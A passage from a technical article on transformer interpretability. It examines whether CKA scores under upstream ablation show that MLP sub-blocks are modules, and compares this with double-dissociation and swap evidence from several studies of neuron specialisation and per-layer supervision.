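| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.01 | The write changed in size, direction or average, and later layers tolerate the change | The length of the write and its cosine similarity with the intact one |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.50 | Later layers need a property that CKA leaves out, such as size or sign | Whether restoring the original length or average repairs the loss |
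| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.50 | The ablation probably removed a small feature that later layers need | CKA without the leading components |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | Most of the write is constant, and the small varying part changed | Relative change after subtracting the average write |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.01 | The MLP depends on the contribution, but later layers ignore or correct the change | The loss with later writes frozen |
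| 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.50 | The MLP depends on the contribution, and the predictions depend on the result | Which earlier layers supplied it |

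## Why a high score is not yet evidence of modularity

Suppose an MLP scores 0.98 with its upstream contribution removed, and the controls rule out outliers, a small sample and untrained weights as explanations. This result does not yet show that the MLP is a module, meaning a part of the network that does a distinct job and interacts little with the rest. That conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence.

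| Claim about the part | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Independence: it computes much the same without upstream input | Its output keeps its arrangement under input ablation, and the controls support that reading |
| Specialisation: it does one job and little else | Damaging it harms that job and spares others, and damaging some other part does the reverse |
| Separability: the model can do without it, or with a substitute | Deleting or swapping it in the running model leaves the predictions intact |

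The CKA score is direct evidence only of independence, not of specialisation. Neuroscientists call the evidence for specialisation a double dissociation, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses it as the test for artificial networks. If damage to one part harms arithmetic and spares grammar, arithmetic may simply be the more fragile skill. Finding a second part whose damage harms grammar and spares arithmetic rules out that explanation and completes the double dissociation.

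Deletion and swapping can also give different answers. A part that does nothing can be deleted without harm, but that does not make it a module. A part the network needs fails the deletion test, even though an equivalent part might replace it without harm. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) tests swaps between networks. The method learns a rotation for each of two trained networks, moves part of an activation from one into the other during a run, and checks whether the second network's behaviour matches the transplanted information. In one task, a network must give as many responses as the objects it has seen, so a transplanted count of seven should produce seven responses. The intact and ablated runs of a single model need no learned rotation, so inserting the ablated write into the intact run and measuring the loss is already a swap test.

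### The case for the inference

*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines a modular network as one that splits into subnetworks with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes Herbert Simon's related idea of "near-decomposability", in which interconnected modules let a complex system adapt quickly because changing one need not affect the others. A sub-block whose output changes little when its upstream contribution is removed is weakly coupled to that contribution, so it meets one of the usual conditions for being a module.

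The transformer's design strengthens this argument. Every sub-block reads a stream that contains everything written before it, so layer 30 can use layer 2's output. If an MLP depends little on most of that stream, training must have made it so, which the control with randomised weights can confirm. A high score therefore does make it somewhat more likely that the MLP is a module.

The score measures only the incoming links from the removed writes. A definition of modularity based on connections also covers outgoing links and requires dense internal links, which an MLP lacks in the usual sense because its hidden units never take input from one another. An MLP could score 1, and so be independent of older layers, while consisting of thousands of unrelated detectors that all read the newest write but have no common function.

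Weak coupling does not reliably produce specialisation either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested this in simple networks split into modules, with tasks that let the experimenters control how separate the modules were. The modules specialised in different sub-tasks only when the separation was extreme, and fairly strong separation could have no effect on what each module did. These networks were much simpler than a transformer, so the point at which specialisation appeared may not carry over, but the result still weakens the inference from weak coupling to specialised function.

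### Relayed information, later readers and rare inputs

The kept write may carry information from earlier layers, because the model computed it from the stream that the ablation then removes. This can make a completely interdependent network look like a set of independent parts. In a model where every sub-block reads only the newest write, each sub-block after the first would score 1 when everything older was removed, provided the normalisation scale was frozen. Yet information from the text would reach the last layer only by passing through every sub-block in turn, and deleting any one of them would break the model. None of the parts is separable, although some people might still call the pipeline modular because each stage has a narrow interface with the next.

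Comparing direct with total dependence can reveal a relay. Suppose layer 20's MLP scores 0.98 when only its own input loses layer 12's write. The experimenter then deletes that write from the stream itself, lets layer 20's attention module recompute its own write, and scores the MLP again. If the score falls to 0.40, the MLP was getting layer 12's information through other sub-blocks.

A sub-block's independence from earlier layers also doesn't show how much later layers depend on it. The first layer is the clearest example, because it has no earlier layers to depend on, yet Lad and colleagues found that any change to it was catastrophic. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), which looks for functional groups among the units of trained networks, reports "stark differences" between the units' upstream and downstream similarity. Two units can therefore be similar by one measure and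 quite different by the other.

An experimenter could look for candidate modules by removing each sub-block's write from each later sub-block's input, one pair at a time. A 24-layer model has 48 sub-blocks, so this would give 1,128 scores, one for each pair. A group of sub-blocks that depended strongly on one another and weakly on everything else would be a much better candidate than any single sub-block with a high score. The test would still miss the joint effects of removing several writes at once, and it would not show what the group does.

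Averaging over a text can hide the inputs on which dependence is strong. Suppose the ablation replaces an MLP's output with an unrelated one, drawn from the same distribution, at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tokens and changes nothing elsewhere. With plenty of data,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = (1 - \varepsilon)^2.$$

If the upstream contribution matters at only 1% of tokens, the score is 0.98, but those tokens might be all the closing brackets, or all the text in one language.

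The damage from an ablation can depend strongly on the text used to measure it. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) zeroed the 2% of MLP neurons in Mistral-7B that were most selective for Chinese. This raised the loss by 8.58 nats per token on Chinese text and 0.013 on English text, relative to zeroing the same number of random neurons. An English test set would make those neurons look dispensable, and even a mixed test set with 1% Chinese tokens would show an average rise of only about 0.1 nats per token. A claim of independence should therefore specify the kinds of text it covers and include a separate score for each.

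### Similar streams that are not interchangeable

A high CKA score shows that two sets of activations arrange the tokens similarly, but the model may still be unable to use one in place of the other. *Ablate and Rescue* tested this on its model with four parallel residual streams. CKA between the streams within each layer showed that, in the middle layers, streams 0 and 2 were similar, as were streams 1 and 3. This checkerboard pattern faded towards the last layer, where all four streams became similar.

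The experimenters then zeroed each pair of streams and restored one of the two. The table gives the share of the KL divergence that each restoration removed, averaged over layers:

| Streams zeroed | Similar in the middle layers? | Recovery with the lower-numbered stream restored | Recovery with the higher-numbered stream restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Yes | 81% | 75% |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | 67% | 82% |
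| 0 and 1 | No | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 3 | No | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | No | 58% | 81% |
| 2 and 3 | No | 73% | 72% |

Streams 1 and 3 are similar by CKA, but restoring stream 3 recovered about 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. Streams 2 and 3 belong to different groups, but restoring each one helped by almost the same amount. So CKA similarity was a poor guide to which streams could stand in for each other.

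Most of the unevenness comes from stream 1. Whenever stream 1 was left at zero, restoring its partner recovered at least 81%, so the model depends on it less than on the others. This is probably because each sub-block reads a weighted mixture of the streams, and a stream with a small weight has little effect however it arranges the tokens.

The experiment restores each stream's own activations and never puts stream 3's activations in stream 1's place, so it does not literally test exchanging streams. The recovery figures average over all layers, while the grouping is clearest in the middle ones. The model is also weak and answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly.

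An ablation score avoids one of these complications, because the intact and ablated writes enter the stream at the same place and later layers read both with the same weights. The ablated write can still have the wrong size or sign, or lack a small feature that later layers need.

### Specialised parts can score low

A low score does not show a lack of modularity either. Suppose an MLP only computes whether the subject of a sentence is plural, using a feature that layer 3 wrote. Without that feature, its score falls to near zero or becomes undefined, even though the MLP is fully specialised. The later head of an induction circuit is a real example, since it cannot work without the earlier head.

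*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) shows how concentrated such dependence can be. The experiment used a 600-million-parameter model in which every sub-block reads a learned weighted average of earlier sources instead of a plain sum, which lets an experimenter block one source for one kind of sub-block at a chosen depth. The model's task was to look up the value that a prompt had paired with a key.

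Blocking the embedding for MLPs in the first third of the network lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38. Doing the same in the middle or last third changed almost nothing. Attention modules in the last third relied instead on older blocks of layers, and removing these lowered the log-probability by 1.73. The weights predicted these effects poorly. MLPs gave the embedding 23% of their weight on average and the current block 60%, but removing the current block from MLPs throughout the network lowered the log-probability by only 1.25.

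Different sub-blocks in this model therefore have distinct roles in the flow of information, and some would score low because they depend so heavily on one source. The evidence is narrow, though. Javadov used 200 synthetic prompts, and the model chose correctly among four answers only 54% of the time. The experiment also did not test whether the early MLPs do anything besides process the embedding. For a specialised part, the number of sources it depends on is more useful to know than how strongly it depends on them, and removing one layer's write at a time is a better way to find that number than removing all the writes at once.

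### Damage within and across domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tests specialisation directly in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It uses 46 tasks from four domains that the human brain handles with separate networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

For each task, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributes to the answer by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the answer with respect to that neuron. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the values from that task's alternative prompt.

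Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains. The results for each domain, in percentage points, form a set of double dissociations:

| Domain | Own neurons replaced, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons replaced, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons replaced, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
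| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is much stronger evidence of specialisation than any similarity score. The pattern also depends on what the model can do. GPT-2 small can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, and the same analysis of it separated language from everything else but showed no finer divisions.

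The headline average is weighted towards formal reasoning, which supplies 20 of the 46 tasks and so 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average drop from 25.9 to 19.1 points. The differences for social reasoning were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15). Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their combined top neurons, so most of the selected neurons differ even within a domain, though tasks in different domains shared just 3.0%. The link between sharing a domain and sharing neurons weakened but remained significant when the researchers controlled for the similarity of the prompts' sentence embeddings, so wording explains part of the overlap.

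The number of neurons selected also affects how specialised they appear. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 0.1% of neurons did about nine times as much damage within a domain as outside it. Replacing the top 5% caused drops of 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it, a ratio of 2.6. The most important neurons are fairly specialised, but several domains share many of the others.

How the neurons' values are replaced makes an even larger difference to the damage. In the same model, the drop within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with values from the alternative prompt, 8.0 with the mean and 6.2 with zero. For physical reasoning, the corresponding drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. Damage within a domain stayed larger than damage outside it under all three methods. But most of the damage from the alternative prompt seems to come from inserting misleading values rather than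 from removing the neurons' contribution. The study therefore supports specialisation much better than it supports the claim that each domain needs its own top neurons.

The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so one MLP can contain specialists for several domains. The CKA score described in earlier sections covers the whole MLP, so it pools these specialists and cannot show that they exist.

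#### Domains without neurons of their own

Whether specialised neurons appear also depends on how one divides the tasks. Armstrong and colleagues applied the same method to two sets of domains in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For English, Spanish, Chinese and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of MLP neurons had more than 60% of their average activity in a single domain. Zeroing the neurons most selective for a domain raised the loss on that domain by 1.8 to 3.4 nats on average and hardly affected the others. For four groups of academic subjects, none of 939,008 neurons passed the 60% threshold.

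A simple classifier could identify the academic subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. The activations for biology and mathematics questions are easy to tell apart, but no separate set of neurons produces the difference. Even a perfect CKA score on such text would therefore not show that the network has separate parts for the two subjects.

Differences in method may partly explain the contrast with the 46-task study. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, which can miss neurons that affect the answer without being unusually active, and their models were smaller. They also call the damage across subjects flat, although zeroing a subject's neurons harmed that subject up to 2.4 times as much as the others. The two studies' results do agree on one point. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 16 to 24 points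 more than zeroing random neurons did, which fits the grouping of code with formal reasoning and means that the "code neurons" are not used only for code.

#### Modules that no single neuron reveals

Saha and colleagues argue that a search for specialised neurons can miss modules, because two functions may use separate directions in the space of activations even if every neuron takes part in both. They look for a linear map that splits the activations into one subspace for each function and a remainder. The map can reorder the neurons, rotate the space, or be a more general invertible map. If reordering alone separates the functions, the network has specialised neurons, whereas if a rotation is needed, it has modules that do not line up with its neurons.

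In one study, researchers trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two tasks with no requirements in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. On an index of double dissociation, networks with tanh activation scored 0.00 when the researchers assigned whole neurons to tasks, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. Networks with softplus activation already scored 0.59 with whole neurons.

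Linear CKA cannot distinguish specialised neurons from neurons with mixed roles because it is unchanged by rotations. If the activations of a network with specialised neurons are rotated so that every neuron has a mixed role, the CKA between the original and rotated activations is exactly 1.

The evidence is weaker for language models. Saha and colleagues separated syntax and meaning into subspaces, then checked whether each subspace placed a sentence near others with the same grammar or the same meaning. Their abstract describes this as dissociation "under subspace ablation", but they measured task performance under ablation only in the recurrent networks. The language result shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not whether the model uses them separately.

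### Training a model to be modular

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tries to produce specialised parts through training. Redundancy in ordinary transformers can make a head look unimportant when it is removed. To counter this, Kerce makes every layer predict the next token and adds each layer's error to the training loss, so that prediction is not left entirely to the later layers. The model has six layers with six attention heads each. A control model has the same architecture and training data, but its loss includes only the last layer's error.

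Kerce removed pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

| Task | Test cases | Supervised at every layer | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving capital letters | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Resolving a pronoun by gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Resolving a pronoun by world knowledge | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

The effects are 5 to 23 times larger than in the control, but the ratio of 23 means very little. It is a small number divided by a much smaller one, and the 95% interval for the supervised model includes zero (−0.38% to 3.12%). The change is also positive, so removing the heads slightly helped. The other two ratios are based on 8 and 16 test cases. A heat map in the same paper gives different figures for capital letters, −2.7% and −0.7%, which would make the capital-letter ratio about 4.

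The comparison with the control also has problems. Kerce lists the same head numbers for both models, but heads with the same number in two trained networks may not do the same job. The control was also sensitive to some ablations. According to the heat map, removing the heads that track names and other entities lowered its performance on gender by 3.3%, more than any effect shown there for the supervised model. And because the heads are in the last layer, only one MLP and the final normalisation come after them, so little of the network remains to compensate for their removal. Small effects in the control may simply mean that those heads contributed little.

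Larger ablation effects would show less redundancy, which is different from specialisation. Removing one head would also do serious damage in a network where every head did a little of everything and there was no spare capacity. Selective damage is better evidence of specialisation. In the supervised model, removing the entity heads reduced performance by 2.7% on capital letters and 0.2% on gender, while another pair of heads mattered for gender. This is preliminary evidence of a double dissociation, from very few examples in a very small model.

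Kerce's two models would be a good direct test of whether independence indicates modularity. They are designed to differ only in their training loss, and scoring every sub-block in both would take little compute. If independence and specialisation go together, sub-blocks in the supervised model should have higher scores. But supervision could instead lower the scores, because a layer that refines a prediction already in the stream has to read that prediction first.
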